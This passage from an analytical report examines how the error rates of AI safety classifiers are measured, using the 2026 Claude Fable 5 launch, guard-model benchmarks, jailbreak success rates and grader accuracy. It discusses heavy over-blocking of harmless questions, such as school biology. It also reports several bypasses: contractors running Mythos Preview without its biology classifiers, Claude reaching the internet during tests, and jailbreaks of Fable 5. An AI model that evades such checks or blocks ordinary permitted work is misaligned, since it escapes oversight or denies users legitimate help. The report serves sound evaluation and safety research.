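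The review is good evidence that no contractor openly worked on a weapon at length, since a capable model searched all the messages. It is weaker evidence about disguised work. Staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, which introduces verification bias, and finding 30 clean transcripts out of 378 doesn't rule out about 35 bad ones among the rest. The review also treated red-teaming as an innocent explanation, although Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

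In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to get an access key and ran models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable. They could use it for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

Anthropic wrote that the eleven-month gap made it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the main worry. He adds that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided the classifiers entirely rather than found a jailbreak.

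A review after the fact can have the same kind of gap. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed three incidents from cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached the internet, which it found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it believed Claude could have got online. In August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that its search for those transcripts had missed some. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, so rereading the original 141,000 could not have revealed it. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

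## How is over-blocking measured, and what did Claude Fable 5 show?

Misses rarely lead to complaints, but people notice at once when a classifier blocks their harmless questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew many complaints about such blocks after its release in June 2026. Published figures for how often its classifiers fired ranged from under 5% to nearly 100%. These figures are compatible because each came from a different mix of questions.

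### Two measurements of over-blocking

An operator can measure the flag rate on ordinary traffic, which shows how often an average user is interrupted and is close to the false-positive rate when real harm is rare. Testers can also collect harmless items that look dangerous, such as exam questions about viruses, and count how many the classifier flags. This targeted test shows how well the classifier separates harmless requests from harmful ones that look similar.

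The results can differ a thousandfold for the same classifier. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is about toxicology, and the classifier flags half of those and nothing else. It flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic (0.001 × 0.5) but 50% of a test set of harmless toxicology questions. Cunningham and colleagues measured an equally low flag rate on live traffic, but toxicologists could still have found the chatbot useless.

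In general,

flag rate = sum over all topics of (topic's share of traffic × share of that topic flagged)

The topic shares depend on who uses the service. If toxicologists give up on the service, the flag rate falls even though the classifier hasn't improved. A targeted test doesn't have this problem, but its result depends on which items the testers choose, and it can't show how many users are affected.

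Either measurement has to include the classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a later version, reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects when it ran without a system prompt. Anthropic ran this test without the production classifiers, so the figure covers only the model's own refusals and does not measure how often users were blocked.

Adversaries can also provoke false positives on purpose. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed this for classifiers that check images together with text.

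### The launch on June 9

Anthropic released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, and as Fable 5, which was available to everyone. Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). Another classifier covered work on building frontier AI models. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered flagged requests. For developers who connected their own software to Fable, flagged requests failed unless they had set up a fallback.

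Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. If each session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, a flag rate of 0.26% per request would trigger the safeguards in 5% of sessions. Flags probably cluster in the sessions of biologists and security engineers, so the rate per request could be higher.

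Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says the company prioritized robustness and coverage over precision to launch sooner. Its evidence on misses mostly concerns cybersecurity. In ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a miss rate of 0.7%. But the attempts covered only 41 flaws, so they weren't independent, and the flag came after 27 turns on average.

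The launch announcement also mentioned over 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. Most of that work was not on Fable 5. In the public competition, testers made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with similar safeguards, and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. A private competition on Fable 5 drew about 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic notes that the testers had no access to the model through its API, which ruled out highly automated attacks. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one for every 330 hours of similar work.

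Britain's AI Security Institute made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a complete one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It called its results interim and warned that the time it had needed did not measure how Fable 5's safeguards compare with others.

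### Is a deliberate block an error?

Much of the over-blocking was intentional, because Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5's cyber classifiers was much larger than in any previous launch. In July, Anthropic published the four categories these classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
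|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing | block |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | debugging, secure coding | allow, though the margin may catch some |

Low-risk requests are the hardest to score. When the classifier blocks a scan of a public website, it may be doing what its designers intended, although the user loses a legitimate answer. Anthropic counts the blocking of a clearly benign request as a false positive, even if the margin caused it. It is less clear how the company counts blocked low-risk requests.

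The cost rule can justify blocking requests in the margin even though nearly all of them are harmless. An operator could publish separate counts of the harmless requests blocked inside and outside the margin. The first count would show how much the operator's caution affects users, and the second would show how often the classifier wrongly blocks a request.

The margin also affects what counts as a miss. If someone gets past the classifiers but reaches only material inside the margin, Anthropic regards the jailbreak as minor, since that material is very unlikely to be harmful. This is consistent with counting blocks inside the margin as false positives. An operator that counted those blocks as correct would have to count every breach of the margin as a miss.

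### 43 of 120 exam questions

The most detailed outside figures come from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a short report with no named author. In June 2026, the tester took 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5 received each of the 120 questions separately through Anthropic's coding tool and blocked 43 of them (36%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 45%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions, which suggests that Fable's new classifiers caused the blocks.

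| Subject | Blocked, of 15 | 95% interval for the block rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 | 27% to 79% |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security | 0 in each | 0% to 22% each |

The intervals are not in the report and were calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method. This method assumes the questions were drawn at random from each subject, but the tester took the first 15 in each. Even the lowest plausible rate for high-school biology is very high. One blocked question was about natural selection in a population of giraffes.

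The report stresses that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but with so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. If the two subjects had the same true block rate, all four unblocked questions would still fall in virology about 5% of the time, and in one subject or the other about 10% of the time.

The overall over-blocking rate of 36% depends on which subjects were tested. It would have been 0% with only mathematics questions and 100% with only high-school biology questions. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. Anthropic treats virology as dual-use, so the 11 virology blocks may have been correct under its policy. Without virology, the classifier blocked 32 of 105 questions, or 30%.

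Professional testing firms also found that blocking varied by subject. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The anonymous tester's 0 of 15 in computer security seems to conflict with that result, but those exam questions ask about concepts, which Anthropic's policy allows as education, while Vals AI's questions may have asked for practical work.

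The anonymous tester calls the results a snapshot, because Anthropic can change the classifier on its servers without changing the model. The tester's anonymity also makes it harder to judge their competence or interests. The report lists its questions, raw results and scripts, so anyone with those files could have repeated the test in June. Nobody outside Anthropic can now rerun it on the June classifier.

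The tool also returned an error message instead of a weaker model's answer. According to the report, one such error can stop a job involving several AI agents. A false positive on a giraffe question can therefore disrupt an automated project more than a chat, where the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

### Bypass claims and a suspension

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives out of Fable 5, and posted screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic added that overcoming the model's own refusals doesn't disable the classifiers, which run separately.

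Pliny counted an answer the model should have refused as a success, whereas Anthropic required meaningful help with something highly dangerous. Screenshots aren't enough to tell whether the answers gave that kind of help. A grader could check by comparing them with an unguarded model's answers, as Anthropic's graders did in the 2025 bounty.

A second claim had much larger consequences. Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed the safeguards and gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

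Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work that the safeguards block as a precaution. It says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

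In July, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets the lowest rating, however many tasks it works on. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon finding should get that rating. The scale doesn't cover false alarms, so it can't help an operator decide how much over-blocking to accept when fixing a jailbreak.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter cyber classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't publish how much more often.

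By Anthropic's own account, the repair probably prevented very little harm, because an attacker could get the same help from weaker models. That made the stricter classifier hard to justify on safety grounds alone. But it may have been well worth the extra false alarms if it helped end the suspension, which had cut off every user.

### Did the August update keep the recall?

On August 7, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier, which it said cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The change mainly helped students and people with everyday health questions. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

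A drop in fallbacks doesn't show that the classifier still catches the harmful requests. In an invented example, 20 harmful requests arrive in a given period both before and after an update.

| | Fallbacks | Harmful requests caught, of 20 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10,000 | 19 | 95% |
| After, if recall held | 1,500 | 19 | 95% |
| After, if recall fell | 1,500 | 10 | 50% |

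Fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases. Harmful requests are such a small share of the total that losing half of them makes no visible difference.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%. The announcement doesn't give the recall of either classifier, the size of the test set or the results of any red-teaming of the new version. It gives the relative change in false positives but not the rates.

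Recall on openly harmful requests probably held up. Anthropic retrained the classifier on rules rewritten with advice from experts, so false alarms could fall without extra misses. The old classifier also blocked a lot of material that had nothing to do with weapons, and allowing harmless questions, such as ones about giraffes, shouldn't let many dangerous requests through.

The doubt is greater for disguised requests. In June, Anthropic defended the large margin on its cyber classifiers by arguing that blocking more benign requests meant missing fewer harmful ones. By the same reasoning, a smaller margin lets more harmful requests through, unless the new classifier is accurate enough to compensate. Only measuring its recall under attack could show whether it is.

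Anthropic could check much of this with little effort by running both classifiers on the same traffic and reading the requests that the old one blocked and the new one allows. In the example, if the new classifier flags nothing that the old one passed, there are 8,500 such requests. At one minute each, reviewers could read them all in about 142 hours. If recall had fallen to 50%, they might spot the nine newly missed requests. They might not recognise a well-disguised one, and they wouldn't find requests that both classifiers miss, but they could estimate how many harmful requests the update newly lets through. Outsiders could rerun the 120 exam questions to check the other half of the claim.

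In June, Anthropic published a catch rate for its stricter cyber classifier but no figure for the extra false alarms. In August, it published a figure for the reduction in fallbacks but no catch rate. Readers can't tell in either case how much of one kind of error the company accepted to reduce the other.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the version released on September 1, repeats the 85% figure, but only for the reduction in how often the biology safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. In August, the figure described the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. Both can be right if such questions made up nearly all the fallbacks, or if the other fallbacks fell about as steeply. The second possibility would be worrying, because those fallbacks include the dual-use and harmful requests.

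For cybersecurity, the company promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a change of policy, since Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. If, for example, 35 of every 100 earlier interventions concerned such searches and all of these disappeared, the other 65 would have fallen to 40, a drop of 38%. Only that drop could reflect a classifier that makes fewer mistakes, because the rest of the reduction would come from changing what the classifier is supposed to block.

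The system card for 5.1 also includes the measurement missing from the August announcement, but for cybersecurity instead of biology. Anthropic tested the classifiers on harmful cyber examples and reports that they "fully saturate this evaluation", meaning they flagged practically all the examples. The accompanying text doesn't give the number of examples, which readers need to work out how high the miss rate could still be. A test that a classifier passes this easily also can't show whether the next version is better or worse.

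To measure over-blocking, Anthropic sampled real cyber-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5 blocked significantly more of these than Fable 5.1, which blocked more than Opus 5. The sampled requests come from real users and all concern an area where false alarms are likely, but the results depend on how accurately the language model labels them. If it labels a disguised attack as defensive, a correct block counts as a false positive, and a classifier that misses the attack gets a better score.

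Another test covered searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic drew the examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. The blocking system also begins with a probe, so the test probably overstates its recall.

The attacks on Fable 5.1 give some evidence that its recall did not fall sharply. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker. The company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. By the rule of three, that attacker's success rate on similar harmful questions could still be as high as 3%.

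Complaints gave Anthropic a commercial reason to reduce false alarms. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Developers can switch to a competitor within a day, so over-blocking hurts Anthropic more directly than wrongful bans hurt a social network whose users have nowhere else to go.

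Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and recently expanded programs that let organisations in these fields apply for Mythos. These programs give some of the people the classifiers blocked most often another way to get answers. They will also make Fable's flag rate harder to interpret, because the rate will fall as verified biologists and security engineers move to Mythos, even if the classifiers treat every question as before.

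## Can error rates from different tests be compared?

The published figures for how often Fable's classifiers fired differed mainly because each tester used different questions. Figures for guard models, the small classifiers that companies sell or release for others to build into their products, differ for the same reason. At least three recent papers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, each on different prompts. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) used its own benchmark. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) used 79,331 prompts from four public datasets. *Exstill* (2026), which introduces a new processor, used a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

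| Test | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ovalle and colleagues | at most 5% | 66% |
| Harsh and colleagues | about 7% | 25% |
| *Exstill* | 90.5% | none in the set |

All of these figures can be right, but two error rates can be compared only if both tests used the same policy to define harm, a similar mix of items, comparable thresholds, the same trial unit and equally accurate graders.

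### Policies and answer keys

Ovalle and colleagues compared seven models on public sets of requests whose labels followed other organisations' policies. Two language models checked the 5,582 requests against the policy used in the comparison, and the researchers removed the 16% whose labels both models marked as conflicting with it. A model called Shieldstral had the highest average F1, a common summary of precision and recall, on the full sets, but it came sixth on the remaining requests. The two checking models were also among the seven compared, and one of them came first on the remaining requests. The filter probably favoured them, because it kept any request whose label matched either model's judgement.

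Changing the labels a classifier is tested against can have an even larger effect. For 85% of their prompts, Harsh and colleagues took the labels from another classifier, Perspective API, and counted a prompt as harmful if its toxicity score was above 0.5. They also tried other cut-offs, which changed the precision of Alibaba's Qwen Guard even though it had flagged the same prompts. With a cut-off of 0.3, 91% of all the prompts counted as harmful and Qwen Guard's precision was 97%. With a cut-off of 0.7, 24% counted as harmful and precision was 34%.

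When harmful items are rare, even the software that runs the test can affect the results. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes two test set-ups that scored the same guard model on 945 chatbot replies, 6.5% of them harmful. One set-up recorded 15 more false alarms and one more miss than the other, which lowered the measured precision from 69% to 57%.

### When attack success rates are comparable

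An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful questions for which an attack got a forbidden answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates future patients' chance of survival. They argue that people often compare rates that measure different things.

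The researchers argue that two rates are comparable under two conditions, which they call conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are themselves worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately estimates its probability.

Success rates from different tests can't be compared directly if the tests allowed different numbers of attempts per question. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of questions and an older method on 31%. But their method collected 392 answers to each question and submitted the most promising one to the grader, while the older method got a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being forbidden, at least one of 392 will be forbidden 98% of the time.

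Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone by asking an old Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful questions, 50 times each, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the questions, the grader counted at least one answer as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

The 160 questions also illustrate poor measurement validity, because some of them weren't harmful. Ten were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but the researchers judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Answering those two would have made a model look unsafe even though the rules allowed it.

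Testers can answer most of this criticism by defining success and setting the number of tries before they start, and by checking that the questions break the policy. They can also publish the result of every attempt so that others can recalculate the rate under a different definition of success.

The two conditions are also stricter than some comparisons need. Suppose one system gives forbidden answers to 40% of questions on the first try, and another gives them to 10% of the same questions after 392 tries. The first system is weaker, because more tries could not lower its 40%.

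### One guard model in several rankings

Harsh and colleagues ranked 14 open guard models by recall, and Qwen Guard came first. It labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial. The researchers counted "controversial" as harmful, but they also report the results of counting it as harmless.

| Qwen Guard | "Controversial" counts as harmful | "Controversial" counts as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84% (1st of 14) | 47% (10th) |
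| Precision | 69% (11th) | 89% (1st) |
| F1 | 0.76 (2nd) | 0.61 (8th) |
| False-positive rate | 46% | 7% |

The false-positive rates can be calculated from the other figures. Harsh and colleagues chose recall as the main measure because they consider misses more harmful than false alarms. A program that flagged every prompt would have had higher recall than all 14 models.

Qwen Guard's rank also depends on the dataset. It had the highest recall on the two largest datasets and tied for first on a third. On the fourth, StrongREJECT, it came 11th and missed 70 of 154 prompts. Those prompts are only 0.2% of the total, so these misses hardly affect the overall figure.

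This ranking is of little use for choosing a classifier to detect terrorism or weapons content, because the researchers removed prompts on those topics, which they considered security issues rather than safety issues. The test included only 173 prompts on suicide and self-harm.

Some models make the opposite kind of error in a different test. Google's ShieldGemma had the highest precision of the 14 models but missed 55% of the harmful prompts. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before answering, ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision and often flagged safe content.

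Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, found similar differences in scores between subjects. They had language models generate more than 100,000 items from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, then tested 19 guard models. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.84 on cybersecurity but only 0.05 on items based on the EU AI Act.

The researchers also attacked five of the strongest models and found them more robust on high-severity categories. "High severity" here means practices that the AI Act bans, such as subliminal manipulation. The attacks also started from items that all five models had caught in their original form. The finding therefore applies to content that is easy to recognise, and provides little evidence about whether the models would catch a disguised question on nerve agents.

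Ovalle and colleagues did include weapons in their tests. Iris, the classifier they built at the company Reflection, caught 79% of harmful requests overall but only 61% of those about chemical weapons, its lowest rate in any of 14 categories. Three other models each caught 66% of the chemical weapons requests. The difference between them and Iris is only seven requests out of 157 and could be due to chance. The gap between Iris's overall rate and its rate on chemical weapons is much larger, and an operator worried about chemical weapons would miss it by looking only at the overall rate.

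### What F1 hides

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. But precision depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, so the same classifier gets different F1 scores on test sets where that share differs.

The share of harmful prompts in each dataset affects the F1 scores in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA. The testers ran guard models on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets and averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight. About 7% of the prompts in one dataset, ToxicChat, are toxic, while 44% of those in another, XSTest, are unsafe. A classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.65 on ToxicChat and 0.86 on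 XSTest.

Equal weighting stops the 5,083 ToxicChat prompts from dominating the average, but it gives each of the 450 XSTest prompts about 11 times as much influence as each ToxicChat prompt. Artificial Analysis also reports recall separately from the share of safe prompts that each model allows, which is more useful to an operator who knows which error does more harm. NVIDIA makes several of the models in the comparison, which Artificial Analysis describes as independent. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts, so others can check whether the instructions it wrote for some models put them at a disadvantage.

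Models with similar overall accuracy can also make opposite kinds of errors. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. Google's Gemma-2-9B was right 83% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini 85%. But Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%. Both models are old, but this problem does not depend on their age.

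Two models with similar F1 scores can perform differently depending on how their thresholds are set. On harmful requests, Iris had an F1 of 88.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, had 88.5%. Ovalle and colleagues then set each model's threshold so that the model flagged at most a fixed share of the harmless requests.

| Limit on false positives | Caught by Iris | Caught by DeepSeek |
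|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.6% | 46.6% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 87.3% |

DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so its threshold can't be adjusted finely. Its ordinary verdicts flag 8.6% of the harmless requests, and getting below 5% means losing many correct flags. The makers of Iris chose to emphasise a 5% limit on false alarms, at which their model has a large lead, but the lead almost disappears at 10%.

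Even a 5% false-positive rate is far too high for a large chatbot service. Anthropic's two-stage system flagged only 0.05% of live traffic. The Iris benchmark has 1,716 harmless requests, so a classifier with a 0.05% false-positive rate would flag about one of them. The benchmark is too small to show which model would catch more harmful requests at a threshold that strict.

### A perfect ranking with a useless threshold

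AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means every harmful item scores above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence or the choice of threshold.

AUROC measures only the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier gives every harmful message 0.9 and every harmless one 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If users start writing differently and all the scores fall by half, to 0.45 and 0.1, the AUROC is still a perfect 1, but the classifier misses every harmful message.

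Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found almost this result in a different kind of classifier, one that screens documents for planted falsehoods before a chatbot uses them. At first their own filter missed none of the planted documents. When they changed the length of those documents, it missed 98.6% at the threshold in use, although its AUROC was still 0.953. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives reduced the misses to 32.1%. An operator who monitored only AUROC would not have known that the threshold needed changing.

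### Errors made by the grader

Most large tests use a language model to decide whether each answer is harmful. If that model is wrong, the system's measured error rate is wrong too, even if the tests match in every other way.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their automated grader against 600 chatbot answers labelled by five members of the red team at FAR.AI, the organisation behind the leaderboard. The grader scored each answer on how far it complied with the harmful request, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if all three scores were high enough. Its verdicts matched theirs on 89% of the answers. The grader wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes (8 of 354) and missed 23.6% of the successful ones (58 of 246).

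These errors distort low and high rates in opposite directions:

measured rate = true rate × grader's recall + (1 − true rate) × grader's false-positive rate

Suppose a grader with these error rates judges which harmful answers got past a moderation classifier. The true rate is the share of test attempts that produce a harmful answer the classifier lets through.

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
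| 0% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 39.4% |

If a classifier's true miss rate is 0.1%, nearly all its recorded misses are the grader's mistakes. A second classifier that misses ten times as much would look only slightly worse, at 3.0% instead of 2.4%. The grader made this kind of mistake with GPT-5.5, marking 2 of 100 answers as successful attacks when the human labellers found none.

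Testers can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate from the measured one, as they would for prevalence. But the check included only 354 failed attacks, so the 95% confidence interval for the grader's false-positive rate is wide, from 1.1% to 4.4%. Across that interval, a measured rate of 2.4% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to about 1.7%.

Having people recheck the flagged answers works better here too. In a test with 10,000 attempts and a measured rate of 2.4%, they would read only 240 answers. They would not see the failures the grader missed, so finding no failures in 300 independent attempts would put the upper limit at about 1.3% instead of 1%.

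The 23.6% also depends on how Timm and colleagues picked the answers. For the two models that were easiest to attack, they deliberately balanced answers the grader had marked as successes with those it had marked as failures. People judged 28% of the supposed failures to be successes. If the grader had marked 90% of all answers as failures, and 28% of those were really successes, it would have missed about 72% of the successful attacks.

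The researchers also had people relabel the 84 answers on which the grader and the first labeller disagreed, without telling them either verdict. This changed 18 labels, all in the grader's favour, and lowered its measured miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Nobody relabelled the 516 answers on which the two had agreed, so mistakes both had made went undetected.

A grader can also make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems fail on half of all attempts and the grader is right 80% of the time on each.

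| | Grader's recall | Grader's false-positive rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The measured rates differ by 14 percentage points only because the grader makes different mistakes on the two systems. In an earlier study, automated graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Testers should therefore report the grader's error rates separately for each system. Timm and colleagues do this and also break the rates down by subject. Their grader overlooked a third of the successful attacks in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity, so comparing its measured rates would make biology safeguards look better than they are.

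Mistakes in a test's labels cause the same problem for false alarms. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) warns that its supposedly harmless datasets may contain some unsafe items. If a classifier correctly flags one of them, the test counts a false positive.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish regular reports on automated moderation that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. But the Act doesn't define accuracy or error, so a platform can comply and still publish figures that can't be compared with another platform's.

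Suppose users publish a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. Software removes 6,000 posts, 600 of them by mistake. Some users appeal, and the platform restores 200 posts.

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removals reversed on appeal | 200 / 6,000 | 3.3% |
| Removals that were wrong | 600 / 6,000 | 10% |
| All posts that the software misjudged | (600 + 4,600) / 1,000,000 | 0.52% |

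The software also left up 4,600 of the 10,000 forbidden posts, a miss rate of 46%, which none of the three results measures. The last result looks best because nearly all posts are harmless and easy to judge.

In other reports, Meta's 0.12% figure for child abuse material counts reversed decisions, while its enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook implies that about 9% of actions were wrong. Because these figures measure different things, the gap between them doesn't show that Meta is more accurate on child abuse than on other harms.

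Breaking error rates down by language can show that a classifier works poorly outside English. However, two platforms using the same classifier will have different error rates for Maltese if one's Maltese-speaking users mostly post holiday pictures and the other's mostly argue about politics.

### Setting the requirement first

In guidance from 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand. Developers should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, and plan how to reassess them after release. Finally, they should explain why the evidence and the plan are enough.

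This order makes it harder to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. A developer that has promised to stop novices from getting help with chemical weapons can't keep that promise with a high average F1 across 14 categories. But the guidance lets each developer set its own requirement. If one promises to stop novices and another promises to stop trained chemists, both can report success even though the first may have the weaker classifier.
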